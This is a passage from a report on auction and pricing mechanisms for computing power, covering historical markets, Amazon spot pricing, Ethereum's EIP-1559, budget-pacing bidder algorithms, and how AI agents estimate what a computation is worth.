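In 2005, Shneidman and colleagues looked back on nearly four decades of work on computing markets and found almost nothing in daily use. They still thought markets were a good idea, and pointed out that earlier systems had never faced real users and that competition for machines was often artificial. They expected the hard part to be what markets ask of users, who have to predict how much computing a job will need, which may depend on data the program has not yet seen, and then put a value on, for example, four hours of processor time a week before a deadline. With artificial currencies, heavy users ran out of money, others hoarded it, and each newcomer's starting balance caused inflation. The researchers suggested trying real money, but admitted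 that scientists would dislike losing a machine to a richer laboratory.

By then, several of the same people had deployed two auctions. *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) reports the results, and its comparison of the two is the best available evidence on why such markets survive or fail.

Bellagio sold extra processor time on PlanetLab, a network of research machines at hundreds of sites. Every user already got an equal share of each machine for free, and PlanetLab had a serious shortage only before conference deadlines. Bellagio received 23 bids from February 2005 until it closed that summer. Most users took only the free share, partly because many experiments were short of memory or disk speed, which Bellagio didn't sell.

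Mirage sold time on 148 wireless sensors in the ceiling of an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. Bidding was the only way to get a sensor. In the first six months, 18 projects registered and submitted 322 bids, and Mirage was still running more than three years later. Bids per sensor-hour ranged over four orders of magnitude, which suggests that some projects needed sensors much more urgently than others. However, about a tenth of the bids came from users who could not wait the hour until the next auction.

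Mirage's users also learned to exploit its auction, which charged winners what they bid and accepted bids in order of price per sensor-hour, highest first. One user wanted all 97 sensors of one type for four hours. A rival had offered 1,590 credits for the same 97 over 32 hours, or 0.51 credits per sensor-hour. The user bid 130 credits for just 40 of them, or 0.81 per sensor-hour, and won. That left too few sensors to fill the rival's bid, so the user won the other 57 with bids of 5 credits and 1 credit. The whole set cost 136 credits, or 0.35 per sensor-hour, compared with the rival's offer of 0.51.

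Mirage lasted because its users had no free alternative, which also made its rules worth studying. Meta plans to offer free versions alongside its auction, as PlanetLab did. The auction will attract bids only if it sells something clearly better than the free versions.

Large companies have had an easier time, since they can make a market compulsory. In 2009 *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* described auctions inside Google in which engineering teams bid for quotas. The operator set a minimum price for each resource according to how heavily the company was using it, and a simulated auction then found prices that balanced supply and demand. Because the teams were buying long-term allowances, they had time to rewrite their software to use more of the cheaper resources. Someone waiting for a chatbot's answer can hardly adjust to prices in this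 way, but an agent could do so by choosing between a large model and a small one.

### Amazon and Ethereum

Two much larger markets have run on real money, and both moved away from open bidding.

Amazon began auctioning spare servers in its cloud in December 2009. Customers bid the most they would pay per hour for these *spot instances*, and Amazon published a changing spot price. Everyone who had bid at least that much got a server and paid the spot price. When the price rose above a customer's bid, Amazon took the server back.

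Amazon did not say how it set the spot price. In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (2011), Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and three colleagues tried to work it out from the published prices. If bids had set the price, it should have followed supply and demand. Instead, it usually moved at random within a narrow band, and the researchers could reproduce its movements with a simple formula. They inferred that Amazon had a hidden minimum price, which it kept changing at random, and that customers usually paid this minimum. A reserve price is not improper, but customers who thought they were seeing a market price were mostly seeing random changes, and they could not have discovered this from their own bills.

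In November 2017 Amazon dropped bidding for spot servers. The spot price now moves gradually with longer-term supply and demand, and customers request a server at that price. They can still set a maximum price but don't have to. Amazon takes servers back with two minutes' notice when it needs the capacity. The change made bills steadier, but customers can no longer keep a server through a shortage by offering more for it. Those who need that assurance pay the higher posted price for an ordinary server.

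In August 2021 Ethereum, a public network that records transactions, replaced its auction with a formula but kept a price that moves quickly. The network processes transactions in blocks, now one every 12 seconds, and each block has limited room. Users had competed for that room in a first-price auction. Their wallet software suggested fees based on recent ones, and users who guessed badly overpaid or waited.

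A change known as EIP-1559 introduced a *base fee* that everyone in a block pays. Each block has a target size, half of its maximum, and the fee for the next block depends on how full the last one was:

next base fee = current base fee × (1 + ⅛ × (size − target)/target).

A full block raises the base fee by 12.5 percent, and an empty one lowers it by the same percentage. The fee doubles after six full blocks in a row, which take just over a minute. Users state the most they are willing to pay and can add a small tip. The network destroys the base fee, so whoever assembles a block can neither profit by faking demand nor quietly refund the fee to a favoured user.

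Tim Roughgarden, a computer scientist, showed in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) that users have little reason to strategise under EIP-1559's base fee, unless demand grows faster than the fee can follow. Blocks then lack room for everyone willing to pay the base fee, and the tips become a first-price auction. Liu, Lu and colleagues found in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) that after Ethereum adopted the change, users in the same block paid more similar fees and waiting times fell. Overall, fees hardly came down, which is unsurprising because the change added little room for transactions.

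An AI provider could borrow the formula and raise its price per token whenever the queue grew beyond a target length. Personal agents would then only have to compare a published price with what a request was worth. This would be somewhat less precise than the inference auction, which can rank two requests that arrive in the same second, but much easier to explain. It would also lack Ethereum's safeguard, which is that anyone can check how full a block was and nobody keeps the base fee. The provider would keep the money and be the only one able to see the queue, which is roughly the position Amazon was in before 2017.

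### What providers sell now

AI providers have mostly settled on posted prices for a few speeds of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced batch processing in 2024, at half the usual price for results within 24 hours. In 2025 OpenAI added a "flex" option, which is cheaper and slower than the standard service and sometimes unavailable, and a "priority" option, which costs more and responds faster. Providers also set quotas, called rate limits, on how many requests and tokens a customer may send per minute. These limits generally rise as a customer spends more.

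A menu like this is a very coarse auction. If a request costs 2 cents at the standard rate and 1 cent in a batch, everyone who would pay more than a cent to avoid the wait chooses the standard service. The provider learns only whether avoiding the wait is worth more than a cent to each customer. A customer whose request is worth 3 cents pays the same as one whose request is worth $3, and both wait in the same queue. But customers don't have to work out a bid, and they can calculate the bill in advance.

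Auctions have advanced further in the wholesale market, where companies rent whole chips. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, described how buyers typically call a cloud company for a quote, which makes offers hard to compare. Auctionomics, the firm of auction designer Paul Milgrom, and OneChronos, which builds trading systems, were planning an exchange. It would use *combinatorial auctions*, in which a buyer can bid on packages and alternatives, such as one type of chip for ten hours or an older type for twenty at a lower price.

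Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) advertised a simpler auction, with bidding open until 31 July. The start-up offered groups of Nvidia's H100 chips by the week, from August to the following January. Customers submitted sealed bids for as many weeks as they liked, and winners would pay what they bid. Computable promised to publish the clearing prices afterwards and to quote a price for buying back unused time.

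These auctions sell chip time in blocks of hours or weeks. A company planning a large job can justify spending a morning on a bid for two weeks of chips in October, but a personal agent's requests cost far too little to warrant that effort.

### How much software bidders help

There is evidence for three complaints about auctions. Bidding is too much work for users, as Bellagio showed. Auctions make bills hard to predict, and Amazon's customers got steadier prices only when bidding ended. They also work poorly in thin markets, where a few bidders can move the price.

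The usual reply is that software can now do the bidding. Programs already bid in Spawn, and wallets suggested fees on Ethereum, but those programs needed their instructions as numbers. Salmon argues that AI agents can instead turn a goal stated in plain English into a detailed bid with alternatives. Shneidman and colleagues had complained that nobody was working on the interface between users and the market, and a language model could plausibly serve as that interface.

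The overhead of running an auction is also no longer a strong objection. Spawn ran a tenth slower, though much of the slowdown came from keeping detailed logs. The inference auction computes its payments in a fraction of a second.

Software does less to make the bill predictable. An agent can keep to a limit of $20 a month, but in a busy month that $20 buys less computing power, and the user finds out when the agent slows down or stops. Some people would prefer this to a surprising bill, but a subscription with a rate limit offers much the same trade-off without an auction.

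Agents do little to fix a thin market, since a thousand of them may still represent only three people who need computing power urgently. Ethereum also gives reason not to expect too much from sophisticated bidding software. Its users had software to choose their fees for years and still overpaid. The problem eased when the network adopted a rule that reduced the guesswork in setting fees.

### Whether the shortage will last

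This comparison matters only while demand for computing power exceeds supply. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that there was nowhere near enough, but he was also explaining why Meta was spending so heavily. Computable says in its advertisement that rental rates for the H100 jumped 40 percent. The H100 came out in 2022, and old chips normally get cheaper, so a jump of that size points to a real shortage, though Computable has an interest in making buyers nervous about future prices.

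Meta's own prices are some evidence against a severe chip shortage at the company. Muse's free allowance is worth up to about $10 a week at the prices Meta charges developers. A company desperately short of chips would be unlikely to give that away to millions of people unless it badly wanted the users. Supply is also growing. Salmon cites forecasts by the consultancy McKinsey of between $3.7 trillion and $7.9 trillion of investment in data centres over five years. He leaves open whether a public market would lower prices or make demand grow even faster.

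Shortages can also end without an auction. Demand overwhelmed PlanetLab's machines before the conference deadlines of 2003 and 2004. PlanetLab had still not adopted an auction by 2008, when AuYoung and colleagues noted that competition for the machines might no longer be a severe problem.

Even a provider with plenty of chips on average can run short at ten on a Monday morning, since building enough for the busiest hour means leaving machines idle the rest of the week. A pure second-price auction would suit those idle hours badly, because a lone bidder in Spawn paid nothing, and no company will sell most of its capacity on those terms. Bredin and colleagues suggested a mixture in 1998 that fits this pattern better, with a posted price for ordinary hours and bidding only when the queue gets long.

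## How a software bidder spends a user's budget

Even a provider that holds auctions only when its queue is long will hold many, and a regular user has to pay for all of them out of one budget. Bidding truthfully in each one can then use up the money too early.

In an example made up for this report, a provider sells one slot in each of three rounds, and the winner pays the losing bid. Omar bids 6, 3 and 5 cents. Dana values the slots at 7, 9 and 10 cents but has only 8 cents to spend in total. The table compares truthful bidding with bidding 0.6 times each value.

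| Round | Omar's bid | Dana's value | Truthful bidding | Values times 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | She bids 7, wins and gains 1 | She bids 4.2 and loses |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | She has 2 left and loses | She bids 5.4, wins and gains 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | She has 2 left and loses | She bids 6, wins and gains 5 |
| Total | | | She spends 6 and gains 1 | She spends 8 and gains 11 |

Truthful bidding spends three quarters of Dana's money on the worst bargain of the three. The first slot offers 1.17 cents of value for each cent she pays, the second offers 3 and the third offers 2. If she multiplies her values by *α*, she wins whenever *α* times the value exceeds the price, which means whenever

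value/price > 1/*α*.

With a multiplier of 0.6, she buys every slot that returns more than 1.67 cents of value for each cent spent. She would have bought the same two slots with any multiplier between 0.5 and 0.86.

Unlike in a first-price auction, scaling Dana's bids does not change what she pays for the slots she wins. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in *Autobidding with Constraints* (2019) that this kind of bidding formula is optimal only if the auction is truthful.

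### How the bidder finds the multiplier

Dana could pick 0.6 because she knew every price and value in advance. The bidder agent that Harris and colleagues designed for their inference auction has to find its multiplier as it bids. It keeps a running estimate, *μ*, of how much extra gain a cent would bring if the user saved it for later. Paying a price *p* therefore effectively costs the user (1 + *μ*)*p*, so a slot worth *v* is a good purchase when *v* > (1 + *μ*)*p*, or *v*/(1 + *μ*) > *p*. In a second-price auction, a bid of *v*/(1 + *μ*) wins the slot exactly when this condition holds. The same reasoning works for VCG payments when a user has several requests in a batch.

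The number 1/(1 + *μ*) is the *pacing multiplier*. A multiplier of 0.6 corresponds to a *μ* of 0.67. Suppose the user has a budget for *T* batches, which allows an average of *γ* per batch. The bidder starts with *μ* = 0, so its first bids are truthful, and then repeats three steps:

1. It multiplies the value of each waiting request by 1/(1 + *μ*) and bids the results. If these bids add up to more than the remaining budget, it bids zero on everything.
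2. It subtracts the payment *p* from the budget.
3. It replaces *μ* with *μ* + *η*(*p* − *γ*), or with zero if that is negative. The step size *η* determines how fast it reacts.

If a batch costs more than the target, *μ* rises and the next bids are lower. If the batch costs less, *μ* falls and the next bids are higher, though never above the user's values. The bidder doesn't need a demand forecast or information about other people's bids. It can't overspend, since a VCG payment never exceeds the sum of the user's bids. A user who runs out of money is still served, but without paid priority.

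In the three-round example, this bidder does no better than truthful bidding. It bids 7 in the first round, pays 6, and has too little left to bid again. It needs more rounds to learn. Suppose the same three rounds repeat 20 times, with a step size of 0.05. Dana's budget is 160 cents for the 60 rounds, so the target is 2.67 cents per round.

| Round | Omar's bid | Dana's value | *μ* | Multiplier | Dana's bid | Payment |
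|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7.00 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 7.71 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 8.45 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 5.38 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 7.71 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 8.45 | 5 |

From the fourth round on, the bidder skips the bad bargain and buys the two good ones. The 6 cents it wasted at the start leave it short of money at the end. Over all 60 rounds, it gains 206 cents out of a possible 220. A truthful bidder would have spent 154 of the 160 cents in the first 33 rounds and gained 132 cents.

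### What the regret bound promises

*Regret* is how much worse a bidding rule did than the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Harris and colleagues use a tougher standard, comparing their bidder with the best bids anyone could have made knowing every batch in advance. They prove that its expected regret over *T* batches grows no faster than √*T*. A hundred times as many batches bring at most about ten times the regret, so the average loss per batch shrinks towards zero. Their proof relies on a theorem from *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* (2020). According to that paper, no rule can improve on this rate in general.

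The full bound also depends on the budget. Let *C* be the highest value a request can have, *K* the largest number of requests the user has in one batch, and *x* = *CK*/*γ*. With the right step size and enough batches, regret is at most

2√(2*x*(*x* + 1)(*C*²*K*² + *γ*²)*T*) + *C*²*K*²/*γ*.

A tight budget makes *x* large and the bound weak. For a user with one request per batch, worth at most 1 cent, and an average of a tenth of a cent to spend on it, the regret bound over 60 batches is 241 cents, although no bidder could gain more than 60. The bound rules out a total failure only after about 900 batches, and guarantees regret of no more than a tenth of the user's maximum gain only after about 89,000. The heavy user from the start of this report, with 5,000 paid requests a week, would reach 900 batches in little more than a day and 89,000 in about four months. The bidder will usually do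 much better than the bound, as it did for Dana, but the proof guarantees little to an occasional user.

The proof also assumes that the user's values, the shared openings of the prompts and the other users' bids all come from the same probability distribution in every batch, independently of earlier batches. Demand may therefore vary at random but cannot follow a pattern, such as a rush every Monday morning. The other users' bids also cannot drift, as they would if their bidders were also adjusting their multipliers.

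### When everyone's bidder is adjusting

If every bidder used the same multiplier, the order of service would stay the same and all payments would shrink in proportion. In practice, users with tighter budgets will have lower multipliers. Harris and colleagues show that such differences reduce welfare only when they reverse the order in which the auction serves two branches or two requests.

In the earlier example of four requests, A1 and A2, valued at 10 and 2 cents, shared one article, and B1 and B2, valued at 7 and 6 cents, shared another. The B branch went first because it averaged 6.5 cents, against 6 for the A branch. If B1's bidder applies a multiplier of 0.9, B1 bids 6.3 cents and the B branch still goes first, with an average of 6.15. At 0.8, B1 bids 5.6 cents and the average drops to 5.8, so the A branch goes first and B1 also falls behind B2. Welfare drops from 14.33 to 13.33 cents,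 a loss of 7 percent.

Harris and colleagues also bound the loss. A branch's effective multiplier is its total bid divided by its total value. If the largest effective multiplier at a fork is *κ* times the smallest, the choice made there keeps at least 1/*κ* of the welfare it could have contributed. In the example, *κ* is 1.12 where the A and B branches meet and 1.25 between B1 and B2, which guarantees 90 percent of the best welfare overall. Differences within a branch can cancel out, since only the branch's average affects its place.

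The simulation covered 60 batches of 256 requests each. Half the users had bidders that aimed to spend half of what truthful bidding would have cost them, and the rest bid truthfully. Welfare averaged 91 percent of what the best depth-first order achieved when the requests formed separate clusters with a shared opening, and 93 percent when they came from logged coding agents. The bidders overspent at first and underspent once *μ* had grown. The welfare figures cover all users together, and the simulation did not show whether users with bidders gained more than they would have by bidding truthfully until their money ran out.

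Better evidence comes from advertising, where such bidders have been standard for years. In *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when all bidders adjust their multipliers at once using much the same rule, and rivals' bids can change in response to earlier rounds. A bidder still did nearly as well per round as one that always used the multiplier that spends exactly the target, provided that this ideal multiplier did not change too much over time. In simulations with data from Microsoft's Bing advertising platform, regret against the best fixed multiplier grew more slowly than *T*^(3/5).

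Gaitonde and colleagues also proved that the market achieves at least half of the best possible *liquid welfare*, even if the multipliers never settle down. Liquid welfare counts each user's value only up to the user's budget, so it is the most that an all-knowing seller could collect. In the three-round example, the two slots Dana wins are worth 19 cents to her but add only 8 cents to liquid welfare. Theorists use this measure because no auction can guarantee a good share of ordinary welfare when people can't pay what things are worth to them. But it counts a request that a poor user desperately needs as worth no more than that user can pay.

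A rule this simple is also predictable, so a rival might try to exploit it. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) analyses a contest between a bidder with a similar rule and a rival free to plan any strategy, both with budgets. The rival's best plan may be to spend heavily for a while and lightly afterwards, which works even against a bidder that responds perfectly in each phase. Constantly changing tactics to exploit the simple bidder adds little, because the extra gain grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of rounds, and so becomes negligible per round. The proof covers only two bidders, with values that come from the same distribution every round.

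### Bidders that maximise value alone

The bidders in the inference auction maximise value minus payment, so saving a cent is worth as much to them as gaining a cent of value. Advertisers typically ask instead for as many clicks or sales as possible within certain limits, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google. One limit is a budget. Another is a *return-on-spend* target, which requires the total value to be at least some multiple of the total payment. Within those limits, the bidder's goal doesn't depend on what it pays.

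Suppose Omar had bid 12 cents in the first round instead of 6, and Dana had no budget, only a condition that her slots be worth at least as much in total as she paid for them. A bidder that maximises value minus payment would skip the first slot, which is worth 7 cents to her, and gain 11 cents from the other two. A bidder that maximises value would use a multiplier of, say, 1.8, bid 12.6 cents for the first slot and win all three. It would pay 20 cents for slots worth 26. This meets her condition, because the 11-cent gain on the other two slots covers the 5-cent loss on the first, but it leaves her with a total gain of only 6 cents.

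When everyone bids this way, welfare can fall to half the optimum, even in a truthful auction. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta give an example with two bidders and two slots. In cents, it could look like this:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Dana | 11 | 90 |
| Value to Omar | 100 | 0 |
| Dana's bid (multiplier of 11) | 121 | 990 |
| Omar's bid (multiplier of 1) | 100 | 0 |

The best allocation gives Omar the first slot and Dana the second, for a welfare of 190 cents. Instead, Dana's bidder wins both. It gets the second slot for nothing, so it can pay 100 cents for the first, which is worth 11 to her, and her total value of 101 cents still covers the payment. Omar's bidder cannot outbid it, because winning the first slot would mean paying 121 cents, more than the slot is worth to him. Welfare is 101 cents, or 53 percent of the optimum, and with other values it can be arbitrarily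 close to half. If both bidders had maximised value minus payment, they would have bid their users' true values and reached 190 cents.

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta also proved that liquid welfare can't fall below half of its maximum under certain conditions. The auction must be truthful, every bidder must maximise value under a budget, a return-on-spend target or similar limits, and the bidders must have reached an equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only its own bids. In this example, liquid welfare equals ordinary welfare because nobody has a budget. The guarantee covers the group's total, so it still allows an outcome in which Omar gets nothing, as he does here.

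Providers would have trouble steering bidders to a better equilibrium. In *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved that even deciding whether an equilibrium exists that achieves noticeably more than half the greatest possible total value is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Information about users helps more. If the provider's estimates of users' values are never too high and at most 20 percent too low, using them to set minimum prices and adjust bids raises the guarantee from 50 to 90 percent, according to a formula in the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues. But the provider could also use such accurate estimates to charge people more.

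The kinds of limits users can set also matter. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) analyzes advertisers who strategically choose what to tell their own automated bidders. If advertisers can state a budget, any equilibrium in which each settles on one choice achieves at least half of the maximum possible liquid welfare. If they can state only a value per click or a return target, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. A personal agent should therefore let its user set a budget.

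The goal that Harris and colleagues chose is natural for a user who pays with ordinary money, because the user can spend whatever the agent saves on other things. A subscription could change that. If Meta sold a monthly allowance of bidding credits that expired at the end of the month, a sensible agent would bid whatever it took to use them up, much as the programs in Spawn did with their savings.

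### Small budgets and irregular needs

Gaitonde and colleagues note that a typical advertiser takes part in many thousands of auctions a day. With that many, early mistakes hardly matter and random variation averages out. A person who uses an agent to plan a trip in March and contest a parking fine in June takes part in far fewer auctions, so early mistakes and chance matter more.

Each purchase also takes up a larger share of a user's budget than of an advertiser's. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta showed that with one budget, their bidding formula comes within about two purchases of the best possible plan. An advertiser wouldn't notice that difference, but someone with five urgent requests a month could lose a large part of the benefit. The safeguard against overspending can also make a bidder miss a slot it could afford. In the three-round example, a bidder that kept its multiplier at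 0.6 would calculate a bid of 6 cents in the last round with only 5 cents left. Under the rule that Harris and colleagues use, it would bid nothing and miss a slot that cost 5 cents.

Irregular needs are harder to budget for. If demand can change arbitrarily over time, every rule has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the loss per round never disappears. A pacing bidder can then guarantee only a fraction of the best possible gain, roughly the average budget per round divided by the highest value a request can have, according to results summarised in Aggarwal and colleagues' survey. If a user's most urgent request is worth 50 times the average budget per round, the guarantee is about a fiftieth of the best possible gain. This is a worst case, but the main reason for a person to bid at all is to get urgent requests served when they are worth far more than the average.

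Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample*, showed that one earlier observation for each period, such as a log of last week, is enough to bring regret back to nearly √*T*. Their method first finds the multiplier that would have used up the budget last week. It then works out how much that multiplier would have spent in each hour, and uses these amounts as this week's targets. The bidder adjusts as before, but toward each hour's own target. Reusing last week's multiplier would be riskier, because the bidder wouldn't correct its spending if this week turned out differently.

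The method works better the more one week resembles the next. This is more likely for an advertiser, whose traffic comes from a large crowd, than for an individual. The method may still suit a personal agent that does routine work, such as sorting email every morning. Access to the user's calendar could also help, since an agent that knows about a Friday deadline can save money for it on Tuesday.

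The bidder also needs to know roughly how many requests are coming, because it divides the budget by that number to get its target. If a user has $10 for the month and will send between 100 and 1,000 requests, the target should be somewhere between 1 and 10 cents per request. Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2022), in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty*, proved that this uncertainty alone rules out vanishing regret, even if all requests are identical and the user knows in advance what they look like. As the range widens, the share of the best result that any rule can guarantee shrinks slowly, with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest number of requests. Planning for a single number in the range does much worse, because the guaranteed share then shrinks with the square root of that ratio. The paper recommends varying the target over time on a schedule, and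 shows how to adapt the schedule to a forecast according to how much the user trusts the forecast.

A provider can see many users' requests, so it would be better placed than any one user to choose the starting multiplier. In Dana's case, starting at 0.77 instead of 1 would have avoided her bidder's only early mistake. But the provider also profits when people spend more. *Analysis of a Learning Based Algorithm for Budget Pacing* (2022) describes how an advertising platform could give the bidder an inflated "virtual budget" when the real budget is too small to spread out evenly. The bidder then bids too much and the real money runs out early, so the customer has to come back with a larger budget for the next campaign.

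Some users could avoid the problem by making the budget less strict. If Dana could borrow 6 cents from next month, she could bid truthfully, buy all three slots for 14 cents and gain 12 cents, slightly more than she would gain from the best plan on an 8-cent budget. Pacing is useful only when the limit is firm. Someone who can spend $12 in a busy month and $8 in a quiet one may do better with truthful bids and a cap high enough that the agent rarely reaches it.

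## What the agent knows about its user's values

A bidder agent can make a budget last, but the guarantees for Harris and colleagues' agent assume that its user has given it correct values. Dana may not know what faster service is worth to her, or her agent may misunderstand her. Even if she knows exactly, she may do better by giving her agent a false number.

### What a computation is worth

In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and related papers, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a program should choose which computations to run. They defined the *value of a computation* as the expected improvement in the outcome minus the cost of the computation. A program should keep computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when I. J. Good suggested it for choosing which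 moves a chess program should explore.

Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of finding its user a flight that is $40 cheaper, and more searching would raise the chance to 30 percent. The extra search is worth at most 10 percent of $40, or $4. If it costs $1 to run, its net value is at most $3.

A bid in the inference auction should usually be even lower, because the search will run either way and winning only moves it up the queue. If there is a one-in-four chance that the cheap seats will be gone by the time a low-priority search runs, going first is worth a quarter of $4, or $1.

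The calculation gets harder when checks are useful only in combination. Suppose a different flight would save $40 if the fare includes luggage and the connection needs no visa, but would cost an extra $60 otherwise. Each condition has a 50 percent chance of holding, and each check costs $1. Checking only the luggage has no value, because even if it is included, the user is as likely to lose $60 as to save $40 by switching, and so would keep the original flight. Checking both conditions gives a one in four chance of saving $40, which is worth $10 on average. The checks cost $1.50 on average, since the agent can skip the second if the first fails. An agent that values each check separately would make neither and miss an expected gain of $8.50.

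Hay and colleagues proved that such an agent often stops computing too early but never too late. They also proved that the best plan costs no more on average than the value of perfect information, which is $10 here. A single search can cost more than that if the evidence stays evenly balanced, so a strict spending cap on each task will occasionally cut off a sensible search.

### When the agent chooses its own tasks

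In the flight example, the user can at least confirm that $40 is at stake. An agent that works unprompted comes up with the task, estimates the value and likelihood of success, and often judges the result too. Errors in any of these estimates carry over into the bid.

Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a success rate of 77 percent but succeeded only 22 percent of the time. If success is worth $40 and the user gets nothing without the agent's work, such an agent would value the job at $30.80 instead of $8.80. Overconfidence does less harm when the agent is deciding whether to continue a search, because if it overestimates its chances equally with and without the extra work, the errors cancel out.

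Exaggeration changes the order of the queue only if agents exaggerate by different factors. *Blind Spots* (2026) found large differences in how much models overestimated their chances of success before starting a task. On one set of computing tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the errors grew to 15 and 41 points. A user could therefore get ahead in the queue because their agent is more overconfident.

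Agents don't reliably get better at predicting their own success after doing some of the work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Claude models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks, while most OpenAI models got slightly better at telling which attempts would succeed. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of finished work, but that asking the agent to look for bugs gave the most accurate probabilities.

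Even an agent whose estimates are right on average will overpay. Suppose it thinks of ten tasks that are each worth 2 cents, and it is equally likely to estimate each one at 1 cent or 3. If the computing power for each task costs 2.5 cents, the agent pays for about five tasks, all of which it has overrated, and loses half a cent on each. The more tasks an agent can think of, the more such mistakes it can make. The user can reduce the losses by comparing the agent's past estimates with what the work achieved, but that is difficult when the result is something like a slightly better email.

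Language models also have trouble dividing a budget according to values that someone else has given them. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The models could see how many points each question was worth and had one token budget for the whole exam. They mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones. In the longest exams, the number of tokens used on a question had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its points. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did serious work on 23 percent of the questions. When told to plan, the models spread their effort over more questions but did not shift it towards those worth more points.

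*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran similar contests of six problems with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It compared each model's score with that of the best allocation of its budget, calculated from how often the model had solved each problem when given it separately at various budgets. The best allocation scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons. This is a harsh standard because it relies on success rates that the model could not see. But when the models worked without tools and the budget was only moderately tight, an equal split among the six problems also did better than three of the six main models. When the budget was very tight, the most common reason models missed problems they could have solved was that they had used the budget on others.

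These results favour leaving the spending to a separate program, such as a pacing bidder, and using the language model only for the estimates. Researchers are also trying to improve the models themselves. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to predict how much work each problem will take and to skip those with a low return. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a separate agent decides which work is worth doing. Across four benchmarks and three leading models, this improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, although the agent also used more of its allowance.

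An earlier method, described in *Monitor-Generate-Verify* (2025), builds the value of a computation directly into training. The model's reward for a piece of reasoning is

log *P*(correct answer with the reasoning) − log *P*(correct answer without it) − *γ* × (number of tokens),

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the answer and *γ* is a price per token. Models trained this way reason briefly about easy problems and at length about hard ones. But the method needs questions with known answers, and a holiday plan has no answer key. The designer also has to choose *γ*, which amounts to deciding what a correct answer is worth.

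Russell and Wefald's theory may need amending for these agents. It assumes that a computation can do no harm beyond the time and resources it uses, because the program can ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for language-model agents, whose results can get worse with more computation. An agent that always bids for more thinking time could be paying for worse answers.

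### Learning values from the user

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that an agent may fail to learn what its user wants because the user can't express it fully or because the agent misinterprets what the user says. They expect agents to do better where preferences are simple. Someone selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer weighs the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things. The value of a faster answer is simple in that it is a single number, but it differs between requests and few people have ever thought about it.

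*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on using language models to learn values for an auction. The experiment simulated auctions of six items, such as tablets and headphones, with three bidders each. Some items were worth more together and others were substitutes, so a bidder could value each of the 64 possible packages differently. Each bidder had a proxy, a separate program that questioned the bidder and reported values to the auction. The auction proposed prices and an allocation, and the proxies of dissatisfied bidders asked more questions until every bidder was satisfied.

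A conventional proxy could ask what a package was worth or which package the bidder would prefer at the current prices. With these questions, the auction needed about ten exchanges per bidder to reach 75 percent of the maximum welfare. It needed no fewer when GPT-4o-mini chose among the same kinds of questions. The number fell to four when the model also estimated the values of packages it had not asked about, and to two when it began with an open question in ordinary language. The proxy reduced its estimates by a quarter to avoid overbidding.

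The time savings thus came from guessing well and letting bidders explain themselves. To reach full efficiency, the researchers had to switch back to the conventional method after ten rounds, and learning a bidder's values exactly took about ten more exchanges than the conventional method alone.

GPT-4o-mini also simulated all 27 bidders, using written descriptions that included dollar values for some packages. The experiment therefore tested only whether a proxy can interpret users who know what things are worth. A model can also guess the value of headphones from their familiar prices, but there is no familiar price for getting a chatbot's answer ten minutes sooner.

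More recent work suggests that agents should learn from what people choose as well as what they say. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that learned from people's choices with one that followed their written instructions. For about three-quarters of participants, the agent that learned from choices matched their preferences at least as well as the other. Most people picked the agent they expected to do better, but those who preferred written instructions were, on average, wrong about which agent did better.

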